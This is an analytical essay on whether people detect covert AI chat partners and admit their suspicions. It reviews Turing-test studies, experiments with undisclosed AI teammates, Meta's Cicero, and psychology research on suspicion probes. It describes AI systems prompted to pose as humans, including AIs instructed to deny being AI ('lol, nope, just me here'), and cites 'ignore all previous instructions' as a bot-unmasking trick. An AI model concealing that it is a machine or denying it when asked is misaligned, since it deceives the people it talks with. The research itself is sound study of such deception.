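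People may also keep quiet after a deception succeeds. Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, sent targeted phishing emails to 14 people at work, and those who fell for them told no one. Some may not have realised what had happened, and others may have been embarrassed. *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) describes a larger test in which some hospital staff reported fear, shame, guilt and hostility in surveys. Someone who has spent a week confiding in a chatbot might also be too embarrassed to mention it.

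Employees should be more likely to report phishing than forum members are to report covert AI, because employees have been trained, know that fake emails exist, and have a button for reporting them. A forum member who suspects a machine often has none of these. But an employee can also just delete a phishing email and may feel that this is enough, and a forum member can scroll past a suspected machine for the same reason.

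### Leaving, pausing and testing

The hidden camera in the job interviews recorded a difference that didn't show in what the women said. In the seconds around the three key questions, women who heard the harassing versions spent an average of 6.4 seconds on smiles that didn't involve the eyes, compared with 4.8 for women who heard the harmless questions. Psychologists associate these smiles with appeasement more than enjoyment. Yet 96% of both groups smiled this way at some point, and guessing from smiling time alone which questions a woman had heard would be right only about 60% of the time. The smiles are evidence of discomfort only across the group, and Woodzicka and LaFrance could detect it only because they had a comparison group.

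Leaving a chat is the same kind of evidence, since people also leave when they are bored or have something else to do. Suppose that 30% of people who suspect a machine leave early, and 20% of everyone else does. An early exit then raises the odds that someone was suspicious by a factor of only 1.5. A researcher who had put the chance of suspicion at 20% would raise it to about 27%.

A researcher can learn more by randomly assigning people to human or AI partners. If 20% leave the humans early and 24% leave the AI, something about the AI probably caused the difference. If suspicion raises the chance of leaving by ten percentage points, as in the example, the share of people who were suspicious would be 40 percentage points higher among those with AI partners. But this calculation works only if suspicion is the only way the AI affects departures. An AI that writes long, dull messages would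 also drive away people who never doubted that it was human.

Staying isn't good evidence of trust either. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use language models around disinformation, members of one group suspected that a participant's posts were AI-generated but tolerated them for several rounds. Strong suspicion appeared only in the last round. A researcher who counted only departures would also have missed the people who recognised the AI avatars and stayed on their video calls.

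Slower replies are even harder to interpret. A person who takes a minute to answer may be rereading the chat for signs of a machine, or may be thinking about a good question. Suspicion could even speed replies up, if people stop putting effort into a conversation they think is with a chatbot. A change in reply speed would be stronger evidence of suspicion if it came right after an obvious giveaway and didn't occur when a human partner sent an equally strange message.

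Test questions can be much stronger evidence. People often ask "Are you married?" on dates, but they rarely tell one another to ignore all previous instructions. Suppose that 3% of people who suspect a machine try that trick at some point in a chat, and that one in 10,000 others does so as a joke. Seeing it would multiply the odds of suspicion by 300. Not seeing it would lower those odds by only about 3%, because 97% of suspicious people wouldn't have tried it.

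## What do Turing tests and covert-partner studies measure?

In Turing tests and some studies with covert AI partners, researchers ask people directly whether they think a partner is a machine, instead of inferring suspicion from early exits and test questions. What the answers measure depends on whether people knew beforehand that a machine might be present and whether they had to answer.

| Design | Do people know a machine may be present? | Must they give a verdict? | Can reluctance to accuse hide a suspicion? |
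|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party test: pick the human out of two partners | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-party test: label a single partner | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Transcript test: label someone in other people's conversation | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Covert partner, question afterwards | Only once the question comes | Yes | Slightly |
| Covert partner, no question | No | No | Yes |

The Zurich experiment belongs in the last row, but most of the evidence on whether people can recognise a machine comes from the other four rows.

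### Picking the human out of two partners

In the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen had 126 psychology students and 158 online workers play this game for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the journal version of their 2025 study. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators saw both chats side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the witness they thought was human.

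Some models received a "persona" prompt to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others received only basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background on the game and recent news. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention.

| Machine | Instructions | How often interrogators chose it as the human | Sensitivity (d') |
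|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% | 1.14 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. The formula is d' = √2 × z(share of correct choices), because an interrogator compares two witnesses and the impression of each is noisy. Interrogators who couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person would have chosen it as the human half the time. They chose it 73% of the time, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model fitted people's idea of a human better than many humans did.

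GPT-4o scored low mostly because of its instructions. In an earlier two-party test, people judged it to be human 77% of the time when it had a persona prompt. The scores therefore describe a model together with its prompt, and a researcher applying them to a covert account needs to know that account's instructions.

A forced choice removes the social risk of accusing someone of being a machine. The researchers tell interrogators beforehand that one of the two witnesses is a machine, so the verdict insults nobody, and an interrogator with only a faint suspicion still has to choose. But this warning also makes interrogators more vigilant than forum members, who hardly ever spend five minutes looking for a machine they know is there.

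Even these interrogators seldom asked a witness directly whether it was human. They did so in only 19% of games, while 61% of games contained small talk about things like jobs and daily activities. They all knew that one witness was a machine, and asking was neither rude nor against the rules. They had less need to ask than a forum member does, because they could give their verdict on a form and could expect both witnesses to claim to be human. Still, the result shows that the absence of this question reveals little about what people are thinking.

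### Longer chats and newer models

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online workers and a fixed time of 15 minutes. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. They had nearly three times as many messages to judge by as in the five-minute test, but this didn't help them. The judges in Zhao and colleagues' study could still pick out GPT-5's written answers fairly well. These interrogators may have done so much worse because GPT-5 had the persona prompt.

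Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They expected it to do badly because models train on relatively little Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written standard. Each of 36 judges sent questions to a person and to the model and compared the answers, with no time limit. Seventeen judges picked the person, 16 picked the model, and three gave the lowest confidence rating, which the researchers counted as undecided.

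The researchers had decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' score didn't differ significantly from chance. This rule makes passing easier in a small study. With 36 judges, a result such as 22 right and 11 wrong would still fall within the 95% confidence interval, so the test can't rule out moderate skill among the judges.

Judges who relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma, were wrong more often than right. Those who relied on what they knew about language models, or on signs of a personal history, did somewhat better. These categories are rough, since the two coders who sorted the judges' reasons at first disagreed about 39% of the answers. But the pattern fits the American results, where interrogators most often cited linguistic style and were most accurate when they sent strange messages or tried tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions".

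The judges' background may matter too. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model had mastered climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Students in San Diego, who could ask each other about campus life, chose LLaMa as the human 45% of the time, compared with 65% for the online workers. Members of a gardening chat might likewise do better than strangers if Marta has to describe how her hands feel after a day of weeding.

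Machines may also be easier to detect in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, human judges were right 73% of the time.

### Judging one partner at a time

In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human. This is closer to ordinary life, where nobody provides a real person for comparison. But an interrogator can call every witness human, or every witness a machine, so the results depend on the interrogator's threshold for answering "human" as well as on their sensitivity to the difference between humans and machines.

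Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?*, ran a Turing test on a public website and analysed 1,405 games. Interrogators judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human 41% of the time, and real people to be human only 63% of the time. Visitors to a website about spotting machines are presumably quick to suspect one, and wrongly calling a person a machine there has no consequences.

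The site also accidentally showed how expectations shift the threshold. When only one person was online, that player met one AI after another. Players' comments suggested they had begun to assume the next witness would be a machine too, so the researchers removed 389 games.

Interrogators who asked whether the witness was an AI, or accused it of being one, were among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen doubt that the accusation helped, and think people tended to accuse a witness they had already recognised as an AI. So where people risk nothing by accusing, an accusation is some evidence that they have noticed a machine, but it is far from proof because there were also false alarms.

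A much larger game gave broadly similar results. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a person or a bot, and they identified 60% of the bots. Jones and Bergen add that players correctly identified 73% of human partners. But both sides were trying to prove they were human, which used up some of the two minutes.

### Reading other people's conversations

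Most people who come across a covert account on a forum read its comments without replying. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) imitated this situation in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*. They had 109 students each read 50 transcripts from an earlier two-party test and judge whether the witness in each was a person or a machine.

The students judged the transcripts correctly 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the interrogators who had held the conversations. The students took the best GPT-4 witness for a human 78% of the time, but real people for humans only 58% of the time. They caught ELIZA in 85% of its transcripts, so they were making some effort. The researchers note that readers can't ask their own questions or see how quickly a witness replies. They also recruited the two groups differently, students in one case and social media users in the other, so reading may not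 explain the whole gap.

Readers of a forum thread are probably less likely to recognise a machine than these students, who knew that some witnesses were machines and read transcripts of conversations designed to expose them. Someone skimming a debate about taxes has neither advantage, so there is little reason to expect them to recognise a machine that the students missed.

The transcripts may still contain clues that people miss. GPT-4 itself did worse than the students, getting 36% of its verdicts right, but later models have done better on a related task. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), models had to tell which of two dialogues was between two humans, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time.

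### Teammates whom nobody had announced

Yan and colleagues' experiment with undisclosed AI teammates is the best evidence so far that people often fail to notice a machine even when it would be easy to say so. The 786 participants believed they would work online with other participants. They worked in groups of three with zero, one or two AI members, and everyone had a neutral name such as Kevin or Stuart. The groups ranked supplies after an imaginary plane crash, debated whom a self-driving car should save, or invented a film plot.

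The AIs had instructions to write short, casual messages with occasional mistakes. Each checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting each time, so that its timing would seem irregular. Some were supportive ("Good idea") and others contrarian ("not convinced").

Afterwards, each participant rated both teammates on traits such as trustworthiness before labelling them, which produced 1,572 verdicts.

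| Teammate | "AI" | "Human" | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 verdicts) | 217 (31.7%) | 358 (52.3%) | 110 (16.1%) |
| Human (887 verdicts) | 245 (27.6%) | 495 (55.8%) | 147 (16.6%) |

The estimate of d', which measures how well people could tell AIs from humans, was 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257). At the upper end of that interval, people would call about 37% of AIs machines, only nine percentage points more than the share of humans they would call machines. In the groups with two humans and one AI, which allow the fairest comparison, d' was even closer to zero.

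Since noticing includes faint suspicions, the "not sure" answers arguably belong with the "AI" ones. Counted that way, people suspected 48% of the AIs, but also 44% of the humans. Leaving out the "not sure" answers barely changes d' either.

The researchers also looked for a minority of skilled detectors and found none. But each participant gave only two verdicts, so this check had little power. In a group with one AI, anyone who labelled both teammates correctly received a d' of 1.35, whether through skill or luck. The check could easily have missed a few good detectors, and on a forum a few might be enough to expose an account. The lack of a link between individual scores and knowledge of AI doesn't mean much either, because those scores also rest on two verdicts each.

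People misjudged their teammates partly because they trusted poor clues. They were more likely to call a teammate an AI if it replied quickly, and "fast" was a typical word in their explanations whether they were right or wrong. But within the mixed groups, the AIs' response times didn't reliably differ from the humans'. The wording offered better clues, since the AIs used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of") and had a more positive tone.

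How well the result applies to other covert machines depends on their design. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 509 people discussed a policy issue with an unlabelled chatbot. When researchers later asked them whom they had talked to, 98% chose "AI chatbot". The experiment had no human partners, so it couldn't measure how often people mistake a human for an AI, and a lone chat partner in a survey is easier to suspect than a teammate called Kevin. But the result rules out any general claim that people can't recognise an AI unless told.

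### Did the participants sense anything?

Yan and colleagues' participants rated the AIs slightly lower than the humans on humanness (5.10 against 5.40 out of 7) and trust (5.22 against 5.47). If people had detected nothing, these averages should have been about the same, unless the AIs behaved in a less likeable way.

Unlikeable behaviour can explain the difference in trust. Participants gave the contrarian AIs an average trust rating of 4.87 and the supportive ones 5.57, which was higher than the humans' rating. Unlikeable behaviour explains the difference in humanness less easily, because the supportive AIs were also rated less human (5.16) than the humans were. Participants may therefore have sensed something slightly odd about the AIs.

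If so, the effect was small. The gap in humanness was about 0.18 standard deviations, so in a random pair of one AI and one human, the AI would get the lower rating only about 55% of the time. A gap of 0.18 is also within the confidence interval for d', which is measured in standard deviations too, so the ratings and the verdicts are both compatible with a very weak ability to tell AIs from humans. They don't support the stronger idea, suggested by ten Brinke and colleagues' theory of lie detection, that people know much more than they are willing to say.

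Yan and colleagues recorded 16,379 messages but don't report how often participants asked about or alleged the presence of an AI. They evidently expected such questions, because they told the AIs to deflect them with replies like "lol, nope, just me here". A participant who got that answer may have stopped suspecting an AI before giving a verdict, in which case only the chat log would show that they had noticed. Comparing the messages with the verdicts would also give a direct estimate of the voicing rate, *v*, among people who later labelled a teammate an AI.

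The contrarian AIs may have made people less willing to speak up. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), which enrolled the same number of participants and probably draws on the same experiment, measured psychological safety, the feeling that you can take a social risk in a group without suffering for it. Groups with one contrarian AI scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower than all-human groups in the creative task, but the difference was close to zero in the ethics task. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) also reports that contrarian AIs reduced psychological safety. A covert AI that argues with everyone may therefore make people more afraid to accuse it, even though it gives them more reason to dislike it.

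The verdicts also don't cover the 119 people who enrolled but whom the researchers excluded from the final analysis because of incomplete sessions, failed matching or unusable records. Anyone who recognised the AI and left in annoyance would be among them, though there is no sign that many did.

The share of people who notice a deception depends on how much suspicion counts as noticing. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) used the opposite deception, with student workers posing as a customer service chatbot. Afterwards, 44.1% of 179 participants said they hadn't known they were talking to a human, 29.6% had had a slight suspicion, 21.2% a strong one, and 5.0% had been certain. The noticing rate is therefore 56%, 26% or 5%, depending on the cut-off. Some participants had outside help, because the students recruited their own acquaintances and a few accidentally gave the secret away.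 There are also no comparable answers from people who talked to a real chatbot, so we can't tell how many participants would have suspected a human anyway.

### PARRY and Cicero

Studies that conceal a machine and don't ask participants about it afterwards predate language models. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues built PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. They had psychiatrists interview PARRY and real patients by teletype and rate how paranoid each patient was, without telling them that a program was involved. Other psychiatrists later read transcripts, knowing that some came from a program, and identified those about as well as they would have by guessing.

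The interviewers' failure to object is weak evidence about how human PARRY seemed. They were trying to make a diagnosis and could attribute any strange answer to the patient's supposed illness. In 1972, hardly anyone would have suspected they were talking to a computer. The later readers provide better evidence because they had been told what to look for.

Fifty years later, Meta entered an AI called Cicero in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private messages and often break them. According to Meta, Cicero played 40 games against 82 anonymous people between August and October 2022 and sent an average of 130 messages a game. That is about 22 messages to each opponent, far more than a typical reader saw from any of the Zurich accounts.

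The players had some warning. The blog post *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022) notes that the site's terms of service said players might encounter bots, and that the researchers deliberately chose not to alert them further. But a line in the terms of service is easy to forget, and some players may never have read it.

Gizmodo reported that the researchers had seen no in-game messages suggesting that players believed they were facing an AI. The researchers did mention one player who said in a chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the league's other players didn't follow this up. A search limited to in-game messages would have missed this player's suspicion.

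Silence during the games is also weaker evidence than it seems that the other players didn't notice. With 82 players and a voicing rate of 0.1, a lack of accusations is compatible with up to about 37% of them having noticed. A low voicing rate is plausible in Diplomacy, because a player who suspects an ally is a machine may still need its support or prefer to exploit its habits quietly. Any rule against accusing opponents would lower the rate further. But a player could also gain by warning others about a bot, and if half of those who noticed had done so, the bound would fall to about 7%. Cicero's games also lasted less than two hours on average, which left players little time to wonder who was writing to them.

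### What a warning changes

The studies that report both a hit rate and a false alarm rate can be set side by side.

| Study | Warning in advance? | Machines called machines | Humans called machines | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game with 1.5 million players | Yes | 60% | 27% | 0.87 |
| Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, best GPT-4 prompt | Yes | 59% | 37% | 0.56 |
| Rathi and colleagues, best GPT-4 witness | Yes | 22% | 42% | −0.57 |
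| Yan and colleagues | No | 32% | 28% | 0.12 |

The people who had no warning mistook about as many humans for AI as the players of the largest game did. One likely reason is that the question "human, AI or not sure?" acts as a late warning. It can make people more willing to answer "AI", but it comes too late to make them read the chat more carefully. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a warning because the studies also differ in their models, prompts, participants and length of chat. Yan and colleagues caution that a warning might have changed their results.

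To test whether people notice fake videos without being warned, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed them short videos without mentioning deepfakes, which are videos that AI has altered or generated. Of those whose set included a deepfake, 32.9% reported noticing something out of the ordinary, but so did 34.1% of those who had seen only genuine videos. Without the second group, a researcher might have concluded that a third of viewers had noticed the fake.

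Other participants learned beforehand that at least one of their five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% then picked out the fake and nothing else, while the rest accused at least one genuine video. The task was harder, so this figure isn't comparable with the 32.9%, but it is only slightly better than the 20% expected from picking one of the five videos at random. The warning gave people a reason to be suspicious but didn't make most of them good at identifying the fake. However, Lewis and colleagues tested a single high-quality fake, and a warning could help more where the clues are easier to see.

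Judges' failure to detect a machine despite a warning is therefore better evidence about covert AI on a forum than their success. If attentive judges can't tell GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt from a person in a direct comparison, casual readers are unlikely to recognise it from a single comment, unless they share special knowledge or see the account repeatedly. But the interrogators' 64% success rate against GPT-4.5 with basic instructions doesn't carry over to forum members, who might never have wondered whether it was human. To find out how well unwarned people detect a machine, researchers would have to test the same machine on people with and without a warning, include human partners in both groups, and record what people write in the chat as well as their verdicts afterwards.

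## Do participants admit suspicion when researchers ask afterwards?

Yan and colleagues could count only the people who said, when asked, that a teammate was an AI, so their figures depend on honest answers. Psychologists have good reason to doubt that people who see through an experiment will admit it. Some have tested this by having someone tell participants about the deception beforehand, then asking them afterwards what they knew. In several of these experiments, nearly everyone denied knowing anything.

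### Orne's good subject

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) reports that an experimenter asked casual acquaintances to do five push-ups. Those who had agreed to do a favour were amazed and asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment asked "Where?" Other volunteers received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each. In one session, the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Even volunteers who had to tear up every finished sheet kept going for several hours, and they later said they had taken the task for something like an endurance test.

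Orne called this work highly informal, with only three or four people in each group, but he plausibly concluded from it that participants assume a study has a worthwhile purpose and want it to succeed. They often ask afterwards, "Did I ruin the experiment?" Such a "good subject" has a reason to hide any knowledge of a deception, because most participants realise that knowing too much makes their data useless. The researcher doesn't want to lose the data either, so neither side pushes for the truth, which Orne called a "pact of ignorance". In his example, from experiments on group pressure where actors pose as fellow participants, the researcher asks, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?", hears "no", and asks nothing more.

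Not everyone agrees that participants care so much about science. *A Scale to Measure Motivation and Behaviour in Psychological Experiments* (Flay, 1972) cites a study in which 50% of volunteers came out of curiosity, 21% for the money and only 7% to help science. Flay also points out that wanting to help is hard to distinguish from wanting to make a good impression, and that participants in one experiment chose to look good when the two motives conflicted. Someone who mainly wants to look good might announce a suspicion to seem clever, or hide it for fear of being wrong. Orne himself thought that participants who become fully aware of what the researcher expects may "lean over backwards to be honest". Because these motives could lead participants either to admit suspicion or to hide it, the only way to learn how many admit it is to count them.

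### Planting the knowledge

Taylor and Shepperd (1996), in *Probing Suspicion Among Participants in Deception Research*, learned by accident how many participants who had detected a deception would admit it. One of eight students cancelled at the last minute, and a graduate student who knew the purpose of the study filled in. When the experimenter left the room, the seven real participants compared their feedback and worked out that it was false. The experimenter returned, finished the session, announced that the study had involved deception, and asked three times whether anyone had been suspicious. Nobody admitted it. Without the graduate student, the researchers would have counted all seven as successfully deceived.

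Other psychologists have created this situation deliberately. A confederate working for the researchers poses as another student and reveals the deception to the participant. The participant then goes through the experiment and answers questions about it. Because the researchers know which participants were told, the share who admit knowing directly measures the voicing rate, *v*.

Golding and Lichtenstein did this in 1970 and Newberry in 1973. Nichols and Maner (2008), in *The good-subject effect*, had a confederate tell 100 participants the study's hypothesis. Blackhart and colleagues (2012) ran two such experiments. In the first, a student in the hallway told 313 of the 624 participants that the researchers would give them false results to manipulate their mood. In the second, the confederate sat with participants in the laboratory and told 69 of the 139 that their personality profile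 would be fake.

| Experiment | How researchers asked | How many admitted it | What raised admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golding and Lichtenstein | Questionnaire | Average score of 2.40 on a scale from 1 to 4 | Stressing that the answers mattered for scientific integrity |
| Newberry | Questionnaire or interview | 20% to 70%, depending on the conditions | A questionnaire instead of an interview |
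| Nichols and Maner | Suspicion probe | None | Nothing, since nobody admitted it |
| Blackhart and colleagues, hallway | Computer or interview | Average score of 1.21 on a scale from 1 to 5 (1.10 for those not told) | No clear effect of a $5 reward or a computer |
| Blackhart and colleagues, laboratory | Computer, for at least five minutes | 36 of 69 revealed that they knew of the deception | Extra course credit for guessing the study's purpose |

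Two other experiments fit the low end of this range. In 1967, one of Levy's 16 informed participants admitted receiving information. In 1998, one of 81 participants admitted to Sagarin and colleagues that a confederate had given them the answer to a task.

These rates differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Blackhart and colleagues scored *awareness*, which meant revealing knowledge or suspicion of the deception, separately from *admission*, which meant saying that another person had told them about it. The 36 people in the laboratory experiment revealed awareness. Admission scores stayed low there too, and offering course credit lowered them further but raised awareness. In the hallway experiment, the $5 reward and the computer each raised awareness by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.

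Anyone who admits to a tip also exposes the student who gave it, but a person who spots an AI unaided has no informant to protect, so the awareness figure is probably the better guide for studies of covert AI. That figure gives a *v* of about 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.64). But some of those 36 people might have become suspicious without the tip, because the experimenter told every participant that they were the type to end up alone later in life.

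Some participants may not have listened to the confederate or believed what they heard, and so had nothing to confess. Inattention can't be the main explanation in Levy's experiment. Hertwig and Ortmann (2008), in *Deception in Experiments*, report that his informed participants performed differently from the others, so the information evidently reached many of them, although only one said so. Golding and Lichtenstein's results are less clear. They gave people false feedback about their heart rate, which normally changes what people say they prefer. Participants who admitted knowing about the trick didn't show this effect, but the rest did. Some of those who stayed silent may have disbelieved the confederate, and others may have played along to be good subjects.

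### Correcting the count

Measuring *v* this way lets a researcher correct the results of an ordinary study. With *w* again as the rate of false reports among people who noticed nothing, the share of all participants who report suspicion is r = av + (1 − a)w, which gives

a = (r − w) ÷ (v − w)

Suppose that half of the participants who notice a deception report it, and that a tenth of those who don't notice also report suspicion. If 30% of all participants report suspicion, then 50% noticed. If 12% report it, only 5% noticed. The raw figure is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

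The formula becomes unreliable when *v* and *w* are close together, because a small error in either then greatly changes the answer. Blackhart and colleagues' hallway experiment comes close to this, with admission scores of 1.21 and 1.10 that barely separated participants who had received a tip from those who hadn't.

With the same invented rates, participants who didn't notice the deception say "no" 90% of the time, and those who noticed say it 50% of the time. A denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of not having noticed. A researcher who began at even odds would become about 64% confident that the participant hadn't noticed.

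### From open questions to specific ones

Most psychologists who use deception ask about suspicion afterwards. Of 77 researchers who answered a survey by Blackhart and colleagues, only two said they didn't, although people who skip the question may also have skipped the survey. More than half described a "funnel", which begins with open questions and narrows to specific ones. For Marta's gardening chat, the questions might be:

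1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did anything in the chat seem odd?
3. Did you have any doubts about the other members?
4. Did you think at any point that one of them might be an AI?

If a participant mentions an AI in answer to the first question, the questioner is unlikely to have suggested it. The fourth question identifies people who thought their suspicion too trivial to mention, but it also gives the idea to people who never had it. The researcher has to record each answer before asking the next question, because hearing the fourth question would influence a participant's answer to the first.

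Orne recommended starting this way and encouraging people to guess rather than accepting "I don't know". He also wanted the questioner not to know how the participant had behaved, which makes it harder to steer people towards the expected answer. In the survey, however, 57% of the researchers said the experimenter conducts the interview, and none used a third person. Encouraging guesses is risky when the aim is to measure whether people noticed, since someone pressed to guess may be considering an AI for the first time.

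Suspicion probes have never been systematically validated, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Researchers also have to decide what counts as suspicion. "I knew Marta was a bot" is easy to classify, but "Marta was a bit weird" may refer to her manners. Blackhart and colleagues had two raters score each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing who had received a tip, and a third rater settled disagreements. The 36 of 69 participants counted as suspicious in the laboratory experiment scored 4 or 5, so a lower cut-off could only have increased the number. Flay mentions Weber and Cook's proposal to treat suspicion as a degree of certainty instead of a yes or no. This suits covert AI, where many people may, like Dev, have a doubt and let it go.

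Reported rates of suspicion vary widely, as these choices would suggest. Stricker (1966) found in *The True Deceiver* that few published deception studies gave any information about suspicion, and those that did reported only a small percentage of suspicious participants. In the conformity experiments that Hertwig and Ortmann list, mostly from the following decade, the share of suspicious participants ranges from 20% to 83%. Students may have become warier, but one of the higher figures, 67%, includes people whom the researchers rated only moderately suspicious.

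### Whether to exclude suspicious participants

In the same survey, 58% of the researchers said they discard the data of participants who are fully aware of the deception, and 8% do so for mere suspicion. Another 27% keep the data and adjust for suspicion statistically.

The argument for excluding suspicious participants is that people who see through a study may behave differently. Kimmel argued in 1998 that the differences are negligible. Hertwig and Ortmann responded with 14 studies of conformity. Suspicious participants conformed less than the others in ten of them and about as much in four. In one study, 26% of unsuspicious participants' responses conformed, compared with 12% for suspicious ones. Awareness can also produce the effect a study is looking for. Page (1969) suggested that experiments which appeared to condition people's attitudes to words might have worked because participants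 noticed the pattern and guessed what the experimenter wanted.

When researchers exclude suspicious participants, they remove only those who admit their suspicion. Suppose that 40 of 100 participants notice an AI and half of them say so. Excluding those 20 leaves 80 participants, a quarter of whom noticed but didn't say so. The researchers could truthfully write that none of the remaining participants reported suspicion, and a reader might conclude that the AI was convincing. Exclusion can also bias comparisons between groups. If AI partners arouse more suspicion than human ones, the AI group loses more of its observant members, and the two groups no longer contain the same kinds of people.

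To estimate what share of participants noticed the deception, researchers need answers from everyone who took part, including anyone they exclude from the main analysis.

### Claiming to have known all along

People may also claim suspicions they never had. Someone who has just learned that Marta was an AI may not want to look gullible, or may sincerely remember a passing irritation as a doubt. Barrington and colleagues' participants may have done this when they reported how quickly they recognised the AI avatars.

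Blackhart and colleagues' hallway experiment allows a partial check, because they asked participants about their suspicions both before and after *debriefing*, the explanation of what a study was really about. Average awareness rose from 1.78 to 2.32, and by about as much among people who had received no tip as among those who had. Some of those without a tip may have been admitting doubts they had concealed earlier, but others were probably claiming to have already suspected what they had just learned in the debriefing.

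Scores for admitting a tip, by contrast, rose only among people who had received one, from an average of 1.21 before debriefing to 1.62 after. Among those who hadn't, the average was 1.10 before and 1.07 after. Debriefing thus led some people to confess truthfully, and hardly anyone invented a conversation in the hallway, since making up an event is harder than remembering a vague doubt. But even after debriefing, the informed group's average was far below 5, so most of them still didn't fully admit what had happened.

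In this comparison, everyone answered both before and after debriefing, so hearing the questions twice could have affected the answers. Half the participants also switched from an interview to a computer, which could have affected their answers too. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, a preprint, describes a cleaner test. The researchers varied whether they admitted to using deception before they asked about suspicion. The admission didn't increase the suspicion people reported, and in a second experiment, what people suspected didn't vary with what the researchers admitted.

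This is good evidence against the idea that any hint of deception makes people exaggerate. It's weaker evidence about people who have just learned that their partner of the past week was a language model, because they can now reinterpret how that partner behaved. A specific question can also prompt suspicion without any disclosure, as may have happened when Yan and colleagues asked people about their human teammates.

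Researchers can separate concealment from hindsight by randomly asking some people about their suspicions before disclosure and others after it. Each group should include some people who learned beforehand that the partner was an AI and some who didn't. If reports of suspicion are higher after disclosure only among those who knew, those people had probably concealed their suspicions. If reports are also higher among those who didn't know, some of the increase may be hindsight. It could still include doubts they really had, so researchers would do best to treat the answers before disclosure as a low estimate and those after it as a high one. The low estimate still needs a correction for people who report suspicion of human partners.

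Orne proposed another check, which shows how much suspicion the procedure and the questions create on their own. The researcher explains the whole experiment to people who haven't taken part, shows them the materials, and then questions them as if they had. If these people report suspecting an AI as often as real participants do, the participants' answers may have little to do with what the AI wrote.

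### From psychology students to forum members

The evidence on whether participants admit suspicion comes largely from psychology students, who had particular reasons to stay silent. Blackhart and colleagues asked 456 undergraduates what would influence whether they told the experimenter if they learned about a deception. Of these, 44% worried about ruining the study, 39% about losing course credit or payment, 35% about getting someone else into trouble, and 26% about looking like a fool. When asked about the average participant, 59% chose credit or payment, which makes the devotion to science that Orne attributed to participants look less important.

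Paid online workers are in a similar position, since they may fear that an awkward answer will cost them their fee. But members of r/ChangeMyView hadn't agreed to take part in a study and expected nothing from the researchers, so they had no reason to join a pact of ignorance. If someone had questioned them after the announcement, their answers would have been biased in other ways. Some angry members might have exaggerated how thoroughly the researchers had fooled them, and others might have insisted that they had known.

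Psychology students also expect deception more than most people do. Orne quotes one who told him, "Psychologists always lie!" The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* explains that economists discourage or even ban deception partly because it could change how people behave in later experiments. Hertwig and Ortmann describe a mock jury study in which one of the six jurors had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the other five said afterwards that they had doubted whether it was genuine, and two looked for hidden observers while they helped. A forum member who reads a moving story has less reason to suspect a staged event, so the rate of false suspicion among students may overestimate the rate on a forum.

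The voicing rates carry over even less directly, because they all come from people whom a researcher had questioned. The 456 undergraduates estimated that they would be least likely to mention a suspicion if nobody asked (2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5) and most likely to do so on a computer questionnaire (3.49). People tend to overestimate how readily they would object, but that applies to both figures. A *v* of 0.52 measured with a questionnaire therefore does not justify assuming that half the members who spotted an AI account would have said so in a thread. Most of them would also have had only a hunch to report, whereas the students had heard about the deception from someone who claimed to have been through it.

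## How can a study ask about suspicion without penalising it?

Only about half of the psychology students who had learned of a deception revealed that they knew, even on a private computer questionnaire. A researcher who wants fuller answers has to work out what penalty participants expect for admitting suspicion, and from whom.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that people misreport their survey answers only when four conditions all hold. Respondents must have some person or organisation in mind, think it could learn their answer, believe it prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. Removing any one of these conditions removes the motive for hiding the truth.

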